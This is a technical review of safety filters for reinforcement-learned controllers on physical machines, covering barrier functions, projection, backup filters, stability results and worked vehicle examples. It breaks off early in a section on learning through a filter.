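# Stability and robustness claims for safety filters on learned controllers, and the evidence they need

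## What a safety filter does and which benefits are claimed for it

A safety filter is a component between a controller and the machine it steers. At each control step, it checks the controller's output, called the *proposed action*. If the machine can carry out that action and still keep to its safety rules afterwards, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise, the filter corrects or replaces it. The command that reaches the machine is called the *applied action*. Safety filters are also called shields, safety layers or run time assurance.

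A safety filter can guard any controller, including a human pilot. The recent interest comes from *learned controllers*, which are control policies that engineers obtain by training rather than by deriving them from the equations of motion. In *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control*, Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026) point out that such controllers are at least partly black boxes, which makes proofs about them hard. Testing is not an easy substitute, because by the estimates they cite, automated driving would need hundreds of millions of miles of test driving to show an acceptable failure rate. With a filter, engineers can base the proof on a smaller component. Whatever the learned controller proposes, the filter keeps the machine in states that its designers have shown to be safe, as long as conditions stay within the *operational design domain*,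 the stated range of terrain, weather, traffic and so on for which they built the system.

Many authors also claim that a filter makes training faster or steadier, and that the trained controller copes better with disturbances or even behaves safely once the filter is removed. These are separate claims, and understanding why requires knowing how the controller learns and exactly what the filter does to its actions.

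### Reinforcement learning

Most of these learned controllers are trained by trial and error, using reinforcement learning. The control rule, or *policy*, is usually a neural network that takes an observation of the machine's state and outputs an action, such as a motor torque. The machine or its simulator carries out the action, moves to a new state and returns a number, the *reward*. This repeats until the task succeeds, fails or runs out of time. Each such run is an *episode*, and the sum of its rewards is the *return*. The training algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions that led to high returns more likely.

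*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) includes a task in which the policy has to keep a pendulum upright for 200 steps. The episode ends early if the pendulum tilts by more than 1 radian. Each step earns 5 points, minus deductions for tilt, rotation speed and effort, so a perfect episode earns 1,000. Without the constant 5 points, most rewards would be negative, and the policy might learn to let the pendulum fall quickly to end the deductions.

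Learning of this kind needs *exploration*, in which the algorithm looks for better actions by trying ones whose results it does not yet know. Some of these actions fail. Failure is harmless in a simulator, but a factory arm that explores freely can damage itself or its surroundings, or injure a nearby worker. Exploration also makes training depend on chance, because random numbers set the network's initial weights, the starting positions and the actions tried. The *seed* is the number that fixes those random choices, and two runs that differ only in their seed can produce one good controller and one useless one.

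### The safe set, and a vehicle near a wall

A *constraint violation* is a time step or episode in which the system breaks a stated safety constraint, for instance by touching an obstacle. A filter that blocks only actions that would cause a violation at the next step will often intervene too late. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) gives the example of a drone that still meets its constraint because it has not collided with anything, but is flying towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it.

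Filters therefore work with a smaller region, the *safe set*: a set of states from which the filter can keep the system within its constraints for all later time. In symbols, let $f(x,u)$ be the next state when the machine applies action $u$ in state $x$. A set $\Omega$ is a safe set if it contains no failure states and if some control policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$f(x,\pi(x)) \in \Omega \quad \text{for every } x \in \Omega .$$

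A machine that starts in $\Omega$ and follows $\pi$ never leaves $\Omega$. If the dynamics also include a disturbance such as wind, a *robust* safe set must satisfy the condition for every disturbance within stated bounds. A *probabilistic* safe set must satisfy it only with a chosen probability, so some failures can occur even when every modelling assumption is true.

Suppose a safety filter limits a vehicle's speed toward a wall to its distance from the wall times 1 per second. At 2 m the limit is 2 m/s, so if the learned controller proposes 3 m/s, the filter applies 2 m/s. At 0.5 m the limit is 0.5 m/s, and a proposal of 0.3 m/s would pass unchanged. A vehicle that always drives at the limit halves its distance every 0.69 seconds and never touches the wall. Hamilton and colleagues use a rule of the same form for spacecraft docking, where the speed limit is 0.2 m/s plus a small multiple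 of the distance, or about 0.41 m/s at 100 m.

The rule works for this vehicle because the example lets it change speed instantly. If its brakes can slow it by only 2 m/s each second, it needs 2.25 m to stop from 3 m/s, so at that speed and 2 m from the wall it will crash whatever the filter does. The rule itself also fails farther from the wall, since at 5 m it permits 5 m/s, from which the same brakes need 6.25 m to stop. A speed limit that looks cautious can therefore allow states outside any safe set, so the filter's guarantee depends on someone having checked the rule against the machine's real limits.

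The control rate also matters, because the vehicle holds each speed command until the software's next update. With an update every 0.1 seconds, the distance shrinks by a tenth at each step, from 2 m to 1.8 m to 1.62 m. With an update every 1.5 seconds, the permitted 2 m/s would carry the vehicle 3 m, so it hits the wall. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *CBF-RL* for a machine whose velocity is the action. If $h$ measures the margin to the constraint and $\alpha$ is the permitted rate of approach (1 per second for the vehicle), then after $k$ steps of length $\Delta t$ the margin is at least $(1-\alpha\Delta t)^k$ times the initial margin, minus an error that vanishes as the steps get shorter. The proof requires $0 < \alpha\Delta t \le 1$.

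### Correcting an action by projection

Cutting 3 m/s to 2 m/s is a *projection*: the filter picks the permitted action nearest to the proposed one. When the safety rule is a single linear constraint on the action, $a^\top u \ge b$, the answer needs no search:

$$u_{\text{applied}} = \begin{cases} u & \text{if } a^\top u \ge b,\\[4pt] u + \dfrac{b-a^\top u}{\lVert a\rVert^2}\,a & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

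The permitted actions lie on one side of a flat boundary, so the shortest move from an unpermitted action $u$ to a permitted one is perpendicular to the boundary, along $a$. Moving by $\lambda a$ raises $a^\top u$ by $\lambda\lVert a\rVert^2$. This increase must equal the shortfall $b-a^\top u$, so $\lambda = (b-a^\top u)/\lVert a\rVert^2$.

For the vehicle, the first component of velocity points away from the wall and the second runs along it. At 2 m the constraint has $a=(1,0)$ and $b=-2$. A proposal of $(-3,1)$, or 3 m/s towards the wall and 1 m/s sideways, falls short by 1, so the applied action is $(-2,1)$. The filter reduces the speed towards the wall to 2 m/s and leaves the sideways motion unchanged. In general, $a$ is the gradient of the margin $h$ and $b$ is $-\alpha h$. Yang and colleagues use the formula because their training runs 4,096 simulated environments in parallel, and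 running a numerical optimiser at each step would slow all of them. When several constraints bind at once, the filter generally has to solve a small optimisation problem, a quadratic program, instead.

### Replacement, projection and masking

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) surveys 47 works and distinguishes three ways to enforce safety, one of which is projection. The most common in the survey is *replacement*, where the filter discards an unsafe action and substitutes a safe one that need not resemble it. The substitute can come from a fail-safe controller, which might stop the vehicle, or the filter can draw it at random from the safe actions, here any speed up to 2 m/s. Hamilton and colleagues use the term *simplex* filter for one that hands over to a fixed backup controller, and *active set-invariance filter* for one that projects.

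*Masking* acts earlier, removing unsafe actions from the policy's choices before it proposes one. If the vehicle at 2 m can choose 0, 1, 2 or 3 m/s, masking removes 3 m/s. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues instead shrink the whole range by a linear rescaling, which requires the full range and the safe range to have the same midpoint. A range from 3 m/s backwards to 3 m/s forwards, for example, shrinks to 2 m/s in each direction. A proposal of 3 m/s becomes 2 m/s, as with projection. But a harmless 1.5 m/s becomes 1 m/s, and the vehicle can no longer reverse fast, which is the safest thing it could do. Krasowski and colleagues acknowledge that their version can be overcautious in this way.

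The *intervention rate*, the share of time steps at which the filter changes the proposed action, measures how much a controller relies on its filter. This rate is not meaningful for masking, so Krasowski and colleagues instead divide the average volume of the safe action set over an episode by its volume at the target state. Their plot puts both quantities on one axis, but a masking value of 0.6 does not mean the same thing as a replacement value of 0.6.

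Researchers often pair a filter with a *correction penalty*, a deduction from the training reward when the filter intervenes, to teach the policy to propose safe actions by itself. The penalty can be fixed. Hamilton and colleagues deduct 1 point per intervention in the pendulum task and 0.001 in spacecraft docking. It can also grow with the size of the correction. Yang and colleagues add two terms, one proportional to the shortfall in the safety condition and one that depends on the distance between the proposed and applied actions. In their navigation task, the second term, before weighting, is about 0.04 for a correction of 0.1 m/s and 0.98 for a correction of 1 m/s, and it never exceeds 1.

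### How a filter decides what is safe

All of these filters need a test that sorts safe actions from unsafe ones. In *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues group the tests into Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, control barrier functions and predictive methods. Filters with a backup controller can fall into more than one of these groups, so they need a separate description.

A *control barrier function* is a margin $h$, positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge, for which some available action always satisfies $\dot h \ge -\alpha h$. The condition limits how fast the margin can shrink, and that limit falls to zero as the margin does. The wall rule is the simplest case, with distance as the margin. Checking the condition takes very little computing, but finding a valid $h$ is hard. Bajelani and van Heusden (2024) single out machines with limited inputs as particularly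 difficult, and the vehicle had this problem at 5 m.

*Reachability analysis* computes the safe set in advance. The Hamilton-Jacobi form finds all the states from which some control policy can avoid failure under the worst permitted disturbance. For a vehicle with limited brakes and no disturbance, these are the states where the stopping distance is no longer than the distance to the wall. The result is the largest possible safe set, so a filter that uses it can wait until the last moment to act. The computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and Krasowski and colleagues put the practical limit at about four. Set-based methods, which enclose the reachable states in simple shapes, scale better but may reject a safe action, though they never accept an unsafe one. Krasowski and colleagues used a set-based method for their own benchmark, a drone that flies in a vertical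 plane and has six state variables.

A *predictive filter* plans at run time. At each step, it searches for a sequence of actions that starts as close as possible to the proposed action, meets all constraints, and ends in a small region known to be safe indefinitely, such as standstill. It then applies only the first action. If the search fails, the filter continues with the rest of the last successful plan.

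A *backup filter* replaces the search with a fixed manoeuvre, such as full braking, and simulates it. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) writes three such filters in one notation and shows that they use the simulation differently. Model Predictive Shielding simulates the learned controller for one control interval and the backup manoeuvre from then on. If that trajectory is safe, the proposed action passes, and if not, the backup takes over. The gatekeeper method looks for the latest future moment when switching to the backup would still be safe, and lets the learned controller run if it finds one. Backup control barrier functions use the simulated manoeuvre only to construct constraints, then project the proposed action onto them.

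The differences affect how often a filter intervenes. Suppose a car approaches a railway crossing and its backup manoeuvre is to brake to a standstill. Past a certain point, braking would leave the car on the rails, so Model Predictive Shielding stops the car before that point. Gatekeeper also checks whether the car could brake safely after the crossing. It can, so gatekeeper lets it drive over. Kim and colleagues prove that in every state where Model Predictive Shielding lets the learned controller act, gatekeeper does too. They attribute the excess caution of backup filters to the fact that the filters usually check whether the backup would be safe, even though the learned controller might have stayed safe if it had continued.

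Hsu and colleagues describe the ideal that these methods approximate, a perfect filter that uses the largest safe set and overrides an action only if the action would take the system out of that set. With such a filter, a designer can optimise for the task alone, because the best achievable performance is the same as in the original problem with its safety condition. Real filters use smaller sets and imperfect models, so they usually reduce performance, in the extreme case by keeping the robot from moving at all.

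### Five claims and their measures

*CBF-RL* is a convenient example of how the claims run together. In a single sentence of its abstract, Yang and colleagues credit their method with safer exploration, faster convergence and robust performance under uncertainty, and they add that the robot manages without a filter at run time. Elsewhere the word "stable" does double duty. It can describe a drone that hovers or a learning curve that does not jump about. These are the claims that need to be kept apart:

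1. The filter reduces constraint violations during training.
2. It improves *training stability* or speed. Training is stable if learning proceeds without collapses and gives similar results across seeds.
3. The filtered system has *closed-loop stability*: it stays near its target and returns there after a small disturbance. Staying in a safe set does not imply this, as Hsu and colleagues note.
4. The filter improves *robustness*, which means that safety and performance fall little when the dynamics, the disturbances or the sensor readings differ from those assumed.
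5. The controller behaves more safely after the filter has gone. The opposite result is *dependence*, where a controller trained with a filter behaves much worse without it.

| Claim | Measure that bears on it | When to measure, and filter on or off |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer violations in training | Violations per step or per episode | During training, filter on |
| Steadier or faster learning | Spread of returns across seeds; steps needed to reach a set return | During training, over many seeds |
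| Closed-loop stability | Convergence to the target after a push; rate of change of the applied action | Finished controller, filter on |
| Robustness | Loss of safety and return under perturbation, relative to normal conditions | Finished controller, filter on, conditions changed |
| Safer behaviour without the filter | Violations and return with the filter off, beside the same figures with it on | Finished controller, filter off and on |

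The rate of change of the applied action is used to detect *chattering*, rapid switching or oscillation that starts when the controller keeps proposing actions that the filter changes. Distance to the target alone would not reveal chattering, because a system can stay close to its target on average while its motors receive a command that jumps at every step.

A result on one row does not carry over to the next. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains robots for two-player contests inside an environment that already contains their filters. To stabilise training, the algorithm also draws opponents from a pool of earlier ones. The pool and the filter are separate parts of the design, so either could be the cause if the learning curves are smooth. *FAITH* (2026), which learns its filter from data, reports that the task return drops when the policy trains without the filter, because the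 policy then never adapts to it. This drop is not evidence about the spread across seeds or about the same policy with the filter switched off.

### Why few violations are weak evidence for the rest

The first of the five claims is the easiest to support, because a valid filter makes it true almost by construction. If the system starts in the safe set, the model covers the real dynamics and disturbances, and the filter applies only actions that keep the system in the set, then there are no violations under any controller. Krasowski and colleagues report that all their filtered runs were safe, as the theory implies, while the unfiltered baselines still broke constraints after learning had converged. This difference is valuable to anyone who has to train on a physical machine, and it may be the whole reason for having a filter. However, the result comes from the filter and depends very little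 on the learned controller.

Suppose the vehicle's task is to stop 1 m from the wall, but its controller has learned nothing and proposes 3 m/s towards the wall at every step. With the filter on and under normal conditions, it commits no violations however many episodes it runs, the same count as an excellent controller. Its intervention rate is 100 per cent. It passes its target after 0.69 seconds and creeps on towards the wall without ever turning back, so there is no closed-loop stability about the target. If the distance sensor reads 0.3 m too long, the filter permits slightly too much speed throughout, and the vehicle touches the wall after about two seconds, still moving at 0.3 m/s. Without the filter, it hits the wall at full speed in two thirds of a second.

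The benchmark of Krasowski and colleagues shows the same thing with controllers that did learn. They trained with replacement, projection and masking on the drone task, using the same safe set, five learning algorithms and ten seeds for each. No run had any violations, so violation counts alone would not have distinguished the three methods. Replacement earned a higher average reward than projection or masking and relied on the filter far less.

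The count of safe trials becomes informative when the filter's validity is in doubt. No proof covers a filter that is learned from data or runs outside its operational design domain. *FAITH* reports that, with a standard learning algorithm trained through its fixed, learned filter, 99.98 per cent of trials stayed safe in one environment and 100 per cent in another. These figures could have been lower, so they are evidence about the filter. The gap between them and an unfiltered controller's results is harder to interpret because it also depends on how the unfiltered controller was trained and tuned, and published comparisons can mislead.

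## What proofs show about the stability of a filtered system

A short proof shows that a valid filter keeps the system in its safe set, but a filtered vehicle can stay safe forever without reaching its target. Researchers have proved that some filtered systems do converge, but those proofs need further assumptions and usually a further constraint in the filter.

### The barrier condition and its proof

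A control barrier function filter applies only actions for which the margin $h$ satisfies

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

at every moment. Multiply the margin by $e^{\alpha t}$ and differentiate:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(e^{\alpha t}h\right)=e^{\alpha t}\left(\dot h+\alpha h\right)\ge 0 .$$

The product $e^{\alpha t}h(t)$ never decreases, so $h(t)\ge e^{-\alpha t}h(0)$. If the margin $h$ starts nonnegative, it stays nonnegative, and the state stays in the safe set.

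For software that acts in steps of length $\Delta t$, the condition becomes

$$h(x_{k+1})\ge(1-\alpha\Delta t)\,h(x_k),\qquad 0<\alpha\Delta t\le 1,$$

and applying it $k$ times gives $h(x_k)\ge(1-\alpha\Delta t)^k h(x_0)\ge 0$. This is the bound of Yang and colleagues without their error term, because here the filter tests the actual next state instead of the rate of change at the start of the step. The discrete proof covers only the update times. Two successive positions can both lie outside a round pillar while the straight path between them clips it. For a pillar of radius 1 m and steps of 0.2 m, the path can cut in by 5 mm.

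*Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) proves the continuous version for any function $\alpha(h)$ that increases with $h$ and vanishes at zero. On the edge of the set, the condition reduces to $\dot h\ge 0$, so the motion never points outwards and the state cannot leave. The proof requires the applied action to vary smoothly enough with the state for the equations of motion to have a unique solution. The paper shows that the smallest action satisfying the condition varies this smoothly if the action directly affects $\dot h$ everywhere and the actuators have no limits.

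A real car meets neither requirement if the margin is the distance to the wall. The pedals set the car's acceleration, so at any instant the distance shrinks at the current speed whatever the driver does. The designer then has to include speed in the margin, for instance by subtracting the stopping distance.

### Staying safe without reaching the target

*Asymptotic stability*, the strict form of closed-loop stability, requires a system that starts near its target to stay near it and converge to it over time. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) contrasts this with safety, which requires only that the system never leaves a set. Any motion that keeps $h$ constant satisfies the barrier condition, so a vehicle may stand still 2 m from the wall, drive along it forever or circle a pillar.

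A poor controller might cause these failures by itself, but a filter can also cause them when the controller alone would have reached the target. Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, add a filter of this kind to a controller that reaches the target from every state. They find that the filtered system can stop short of the target, circle forever or move away without bound.

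### A goal behind an obstacle

Suppose a round obstacle of radius 1 m is centered at the origin, and the goal is at $(3,0)$. The vehicle starts at $(-3,0)$ and can change its velocity instantly, as in the wall example. Its controller proposes a velocity straight toward the goal, with speed equal to the remaining distance times 1 per second. The filter uses the distance to the obstacle's surface as its margin, with $\alpha=1$ per second, and corrects by projection.

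At the start, the controller proposes 6 m/s and the filter applies 2 m/s. The vehicle then slows down as it approaches $(-1,0)$, as it did in front of the wall. The proposed action there is $(4,0)$, which points straight into the obstacle, so the filter cancels the whole command. The vehicle stops 4 m from its goal without violating any constraint.

A stop that the filter creates must lie on the edge of the safe set. While the filter intervenes, it holds $\dot h$ at exactly $-\alpha h$. A vehicle at rest has $\dot h=0$, so $h$ must also be 0. Mestres and colleagues prove this for general systems in which the action enters the dynamics linearly. They add that the choice of $h$ and $\alpha$ does not move the stops, so a less cautious filter only brings the vehicle to the same place sooner.

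A vehicle that starts slightly off the axis gets past. Let $r$ be its distance from the obstacle's centre and $\varphi$ its angle from the negative $x$-axis, seen from that centre. The filter changes only the part of the velocity that points towards the centre, so the sideways part of the command survives:

$$r\,\dot\varphi = 3\sin\varphi .$$

While the vehicle is on the surface, a small angle grows by a factor of $e$ every third of a second. The vehicle slides round to $\varphi=109.5^\circ$, where the straight line to the goal clears the obstacle, and the filter stops intervening. Solving the equation shows that this takes 3.3 seconds from a start 1 cm off the axis, 4.1 seconds from 1 mm off, and only 6.4 seconds from a thousandth of a millimetre off.

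The point $(-1,0)$ is therefore a *saddle*, which attracts along one direction and repels along another. The system ends there only if it starts exactly on the axis, and those starting points fill no area. Mestres and colleagues show that the starting points leading to a saddle in the plane generally fill no area. A test with random starting positions would almost certainly not reveal that the system can stop at this point, but a noise-free simulation with the start, obstacle and goal in line would reveal it every time.

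### When the stopping point attracts

Now give the controller separate gains, $k_x$ for the forward error and $k_y$ for the sideways error. On the surface near $(-1,0)$, the angle follows

$$\dot\varphi \approx (4k_x-k_y)\,\varphi ,$$

so the stop attracts nearby vehicles once $k_y>4k_x$. The 4 is one plus the distance from the goal to the obstacle's centre, divided by the obstacle's radius. The condition that Mestres and colleagues derive for round obstacles gives the same threshold.

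With $k_x=1$ and $k_y=6$ per second, two further stops, both saddles, appear at $(-0.6,\pm0.8)$, and $(-1,0)$ now attracts. Every start within 53° of the negative $x$-axis, measured from the obstacle's centre, ends at $(-1,0)$, however far away it is. For example, a vehicle that starts 3 m in front of the centre and up to 4 m to either side ends there. The controller removes the sideways error first, which puts the vehicle directly in front of the obstacle and keeps it there.

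Swapping the two gains removes the attracting equilibrium and leaves a single saddle, even though both controllers converge at the same rates, 1 and 6 per second, without the filter. Mestres and colleagues prove that, for linear systems in the plane with as many independent inputs as state variables, the convergence rates of the unfiltered system do not determine whether the filter will create an attracting equilibrium. A convincing stability test without the filter can therefore be a poor guide to the stability of the filtered system.

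Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020) discovered attracting stops before this analysis, in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*. They studied a controller that chooses the smallest action satisfying both the barrier condition and a requirement that a *Lyapunov function* $V$ decrease. A Lyapunov function is like an energy, zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If the two conditions conflict, the controller keeps the barrier condition and relaxes the other. In their simulation, the obstacle is a circle of radius 1.5 around $(0,3)$, the target is the origin, and $V=3x_1^2+0.5x_2^2$. Vehicles stop at $(0,4.5)$, on the side of the obstacle farthest from the target, including one that starts well away at $(4,4)$.

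Reis and colleagues test whether the stop attracts by comparing curvatures. At the stop, the gradients of $V$ and $h$ are parallel, $\nabla V=c\nabla h$, and the stop attracts if the second derivative of $V$ exceeds $c$ times that of $h$. In their example, $c=3$ and the difference along the boundary is $6-3=3$, so the stop attracts. As stated, their theorem requires this inequality in every direction, and their own example fails it because the difference perpendicular to the boundary is $1-3=-2$. However, their proof uses only directions along the boundary, so the inequality only has to hold in those directions.

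Retuning the controller does not always prevent a stop from attracting trajectories. Mestres and colleagues construct an obstacle with a dent on the side away from the goal, where the stop attracts for every positive choice of $k_x$ and $k_y$. They also give a system with one input and two state variables in which a stop attracts under every linear controller that would otherwise reach the target, though a nonlinear controller might avoid this.

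A stopping point away from the goal is hard to avoid. No continuous control law can safely bring every start to the goal around a bounded obstacle, because some vehicles must pass on the left and others on the right, and the law cannot send those on the dividing line to either side. Mestres and colleagues prove that, in the plane with one such obstacle and barring borderline cases, the filter creates an odd number of stopping points, with one more saddle than attracting points, so the best outcome for this type of filter is a single saddle. The example has one saddle when the gains are equal, and two saddles and one attracting point when the sideways gain is 6.

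Changing the filter's optimisation problem can remove stops on the boundary. Reis and colleagues let the Lyapunov function rotate about the target as the vehicle nears the obstacle, and add a constraint that keeps its gradient from lining up with the barrier function's. Their theorem rules out boundary stops but does not prove that the vehicle reaches the target from every starting point, although it does so from all those simulated. Designs that combine a barrier and a Lyapunov condition can also create stops in the interior of the safe set. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) locates all of them for systems in which the action enters linearly, and proposes its own modification to the optimisation problem.

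### Circling and running away

In three dimensions, a filtered system can also circle. Mestres and colleagues place a ball of radius 1 at $(2,0,0)$, with the target at the origin. Without the filter, the first coordinate decays at a rate of 1 per second, while the other two decay at 6 per second and rotate about the first axis. With the filter, the system has a closed orbit on the far side of the ball, a circle of radius 0.92 that takes 6.3 seconds to complete. As with the stops, no choice of $h$ or $\alpha$ removes this orbit.

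This orbit repels nearby paths. Applying the angle calculation to the ball shows that a system slightly inside the circle spirals in to a stop at $(3,0,0)$, while one slightly outside moves round the ball towards the target. The stop in the middle is a greater threat than the orbit because it attracts nearby paths. Mestres and colleagues prove that, in the plane, a large enough constant $\alpha$ rules out closed orbits, so every path that stays bounded ends at the target or at a stop.

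Paths need not stay bounded, however. Consider a system with

$$\dot x_1=x_1+x_2,\qquad \dot x_2=u,$$

where $x_1$ might be a tilt that grows by itself and that the controller can counter only by making $x_2$ negative. Suppose the safety rule is $x_2\ge-1$. Then $\dot x_1\ge x_1-1$, and from any start with $x_1>1$ the tilt grows without limit under every controller that respects the rule. The filter does its job perfectly, but the constraint forbids the action that would save the system.

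The example is an instance of a result by Mestres and colleagues, who show that every linear system with fewer inputs than state variables has some safe set with this defect. They also give conditions that prevent it. If the boundary of the safe set is bounded, as it is around a single obstacle, then for any bounded region of starting states, a large enough constant $\alpha$ keeps the paths bounded.

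The filter leaves the target's stability fully intact when the safe set consists of all states where a Lyapunov function of the unfiltered system is below some level. Every trajectory that starts in this set reaches the target, but the controller already keeps the system in the set, so the filter never intervenes. The result is of little use for learned controllers, because a Lyapunov function is usually not known for them.

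### Attraction back to the safe set

Stability theorems for barrier filters often concern the safe set instead of the target. Outside the safe set, $h$ is negative, so wherever the barrier condition $\dot h\ge-\alpha h$ still holds, $\dot h$ is positive and $h$ increases toward zero. Xu and colleagues use this to prove that the safe set is asymptotically stable, with a Lyapunov function that equals $-h$ outside the set. They assume that the barrier condition holds on an open region containing the whole safe set, and that either the safe set is closed and bounded or the motion continues for all time.

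Suppose the vehicle must stay behind a line painted in front of the wall, and a gust pushes it 0.3 m over. The filter now requires it to retreat, at first at 0.3 m/s or more, and its distance over the line shrinks towards zero. Once the vehicle is back behind the line, the theorem gives no further information about where it goes. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) restates the result in the usual shorthand, that the set is "forward invariant and asymptotically stable". Here "asymptotically stable" means that the vehicle returns to the set, but the blocked-goal example shows that it may not reach its goal.

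### How far a steady disturbance can push the system

Attraction to the safe set also limits the effect of model error. Xu and colleagues show that the guarantee still holds under a small enough disturbance that shrinks to zero at the edge of the set. If a small disturbance persists there, a weaker guarantee holds for a slightly larger set.

Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, make the size of that larger set explicit. They call a set *input-to-state safe* if the system stays within an enlarged version of it, where the enlargement depends on the largest disturbance and shrinks to nothing with it. Suppose the disturbance can reduce $\dot h$ by at most $\delta$:

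$$\dot h\ge-\alpha h-\delta .$$

The shifted margin $\eta=h+\delta/\alpha$ satisfies $\dot\eta\ge-\alpha\eta$, which is the original barrier condition with $\eta$ in place of $h$. If $\eta$ starts at zero or above, it therefore never becomes negative, and the margin $h$ never falls below $-\delta/\alpha$.

Suppose the floor under the vehicle slopes, adding an unmodelled drift of 0.2 m/s towards the wall. The filter permits an approach speed equal to the distance from the painted line, so the true approach speed can be that distance plus 0.2. This speed falls to zero only when the vehicle is 0.2 m beyond the line, where the drift cancels the 0.2 m/s retreat that the filter commands. If the controller pushes forward constantly from 2 m away, the vehicle crosses the line after 2.4 seconds and settles 0.2 m past it. A controller that keeps the vehicle well away from the line never brings it near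 this limit.

Doubling $\alpha$ to 2 per second halves the breach to 0.1 m, but it also permits 4 m/s at a distance of 2 m, which requires stronger brakes and faster updates. A designer who knows the bound on the drift can instead move the line back by 0.2 m or lower every speed limit by 0.2 m/s. No choice of $\alpha$ corrects for a sensor that reads 0.3 m too long, because the filter then enforces the rule in the wrong place and the vehicle can settle 0.3 m beyond the line.

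This applies only if the bound $\delta$ exists. Kolathaya and Ames give the system $\dot x=-x+x^2u$ with the limit $x\le2$. With $u=0$, the state decays towards zero and the set is safe. But with a constant disturbance of 1 added to the action, a state that starts at the limit reaches infinity in 0.69 seconds, because the disturbance is multiplied by $x^2$ and its effect increases as the state grows. Applying $u=-x^2$ restores a bound, with a breach of at most a quarter of the squared disturbance, here 0.25. Even at the limit, this correction requires an action of $-4$, where the original controller needed none. Their theory also assumes that the disturbance adds to the action, as an error in motor output does.

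### Adding a stability condition to a predictive filter

A predictive filter already plans ahead for safety, and a designer can require the plan to make progress towards a target as well. Milios, Wabersich and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters*, give each plan a cost,

$$J=\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\ell(x_i,u_i)+V_f(x_N),$$

where $\ell$ measures the distance from the target at each of $N$ steps and $V_f$ estimates the cost of the rest of the journey. The filter still chooses the safe plan whose first action is closest to the proposed one, but only among plans whose cost is within a budget. If the chosen plan at step $k$ costs $V_k$, the next budget is at most

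$$V_k-\zeta\,\ell(x_k,u_k),$$

where $\zeta$ is never smaller than some fixed positive number.

Suppose the step cost $\ell$ is the squared distance to the target, and the vehicle is 2 m away, so the current step cost is 4. If its current plan has a cost of 10, the next plan may have a cost of at most 8 with $\zeta=0.5$, or 9.6 with $\zeta=0.1$. The smaller $\zeta$ therefore leaves the learned controller more freedom. Since costs cannot be negative, the sum of all future step costs is at most $V_0/\zeta$, which is 100 for $\zeta=0.1$. The vehicle can therefore be 2 m or more from the target for at most 25 steps, however bad the proposed actions are. Because the sum is finite, the step costs must converge to zero, and so must the distance.

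The proof also has to show that a permitted plan always exists. Milios and colleagues assume that after each step there is a safe plan within the next budget. Designers usually construct one by dropping the first action of the old plan and adding an action from a known stabilising controller at the end. The initial budget must be large enough to permit at least one safe plan, and it must be small when the system starts near the target. The model must predict the next state exactly.

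Under these assumptions, Milios and colleagues prove what they call bounded convergence, meaning that the system stays within a range set by its starting state and eventually reaches the target. It may still pass through the target and leave before settling there. Under uniform asymptotic stability, which is stricter, a system that reaches the target must stay there. Milios and colleagues suggest bounded convergence for collecting training data, where the machine must return to a starting point between runs, and uniform asymptotic stability for tasks such as lane keeping.

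In the blocked-goal example, waiting at $(-1,0)$ would use up part of the budget at every step, until only plans that go round the obstacle remained. The theorem covers this starting point only if the horizon is long enough to contain such a plan. The impossibility result for continuous control laws does not apply, because an optimiser can switch abruptly from a plan that passes the obstacle on the left to one that passes it on the right.

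*Predictive stability filters for nonlinear dynamical systems affected by disturbances* (2024) extends the approach to systems with disturbances by requiring a Lyapunov function to decrease relative to a plan the filter already has. In its driving example, relaxing this requirement makes the filter intervene less. The filter provides this stability, as it does safety, by restricting what the learned controller can do.

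### Which claims a proof supports, and what to check

| Claim about the filtered system | What the proof needs | What to check on the machine |
|---|---|---|
| It never leaves the safe set | A valid margin, an exact model and state, and a permitted action in every safe state | Actuator limits, delays, update period, sensor error |
| It returns after a push | The barrier condition also holds outside the set | How far out the actuators can still reverse the motion |
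| It leaves by at most a stated amount | A bound on how much disturbances reduce $\dot h$ | The largest drift in operation, including near the boundary |
| It converges to the target | A stability condition in the filter, or an analysis that excludes attracting stops, closed orbits and unbounded paths | Whether the optimiser finishes in time; stops and slow passages near obstacles |

The checks in the table address failures that have happened. Kolathaya and Ames recall earlier barrier-function work in which small sensing errors took a car over the edge of a narrow lane, and delays in sensing and actuation led to collisions between flying robots. The usual remedy was a buffer of guessed size. Input-to-state safety replaces the guess with a calculation, but the calculation depends on an accurate disturbance bound, and a bound measured in calm conditions may not hold in a gust.

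For barrier filters, engineers have to check the convergence claim for each learned controller. When the action is a velocity, they can scan the boundary of the safe set for states where the controller's proposal points straight out, because the filtered system could stop there. They can then compare the proposals on either side of each possible stop. If these lead back along the boundary towards the stop, it attracts nearby states. If they lead away, it is a saddle or, in three dimensions, repels in every direction along the surface. The scan works for neural networks as well as formulas, but engineers have to repeat it after every retraining because the stops can move.

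## What theory says about learning through a filter

Proofs about a filtered system usually treat the controller as fixed. During training, the controller keeps changing, and it learns from experience that has passed through the filter. A permissive enough filter does not lower the best return a learner can eventually reach, but projection can hide information the learner needs to reach it.

### The filter as part of the environment

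Reinforcement learning theory describes a task as a *Markov decision process*: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. With a filter in between, the learner still sends out actions and receives rewards and new states, so it faces another decision process of the same kind. If $\phi(x,u)$ is the action the filter applies when the controller proposes $u$ in state $x$, this *filtered* process has the rewards and transition probabilities

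$$r_\phi(x,u)=r(x,\phi(x,u)),\qquad P_\phi(x'\mid x,u)=P(x'\mid x,\phi(x,u)).$$

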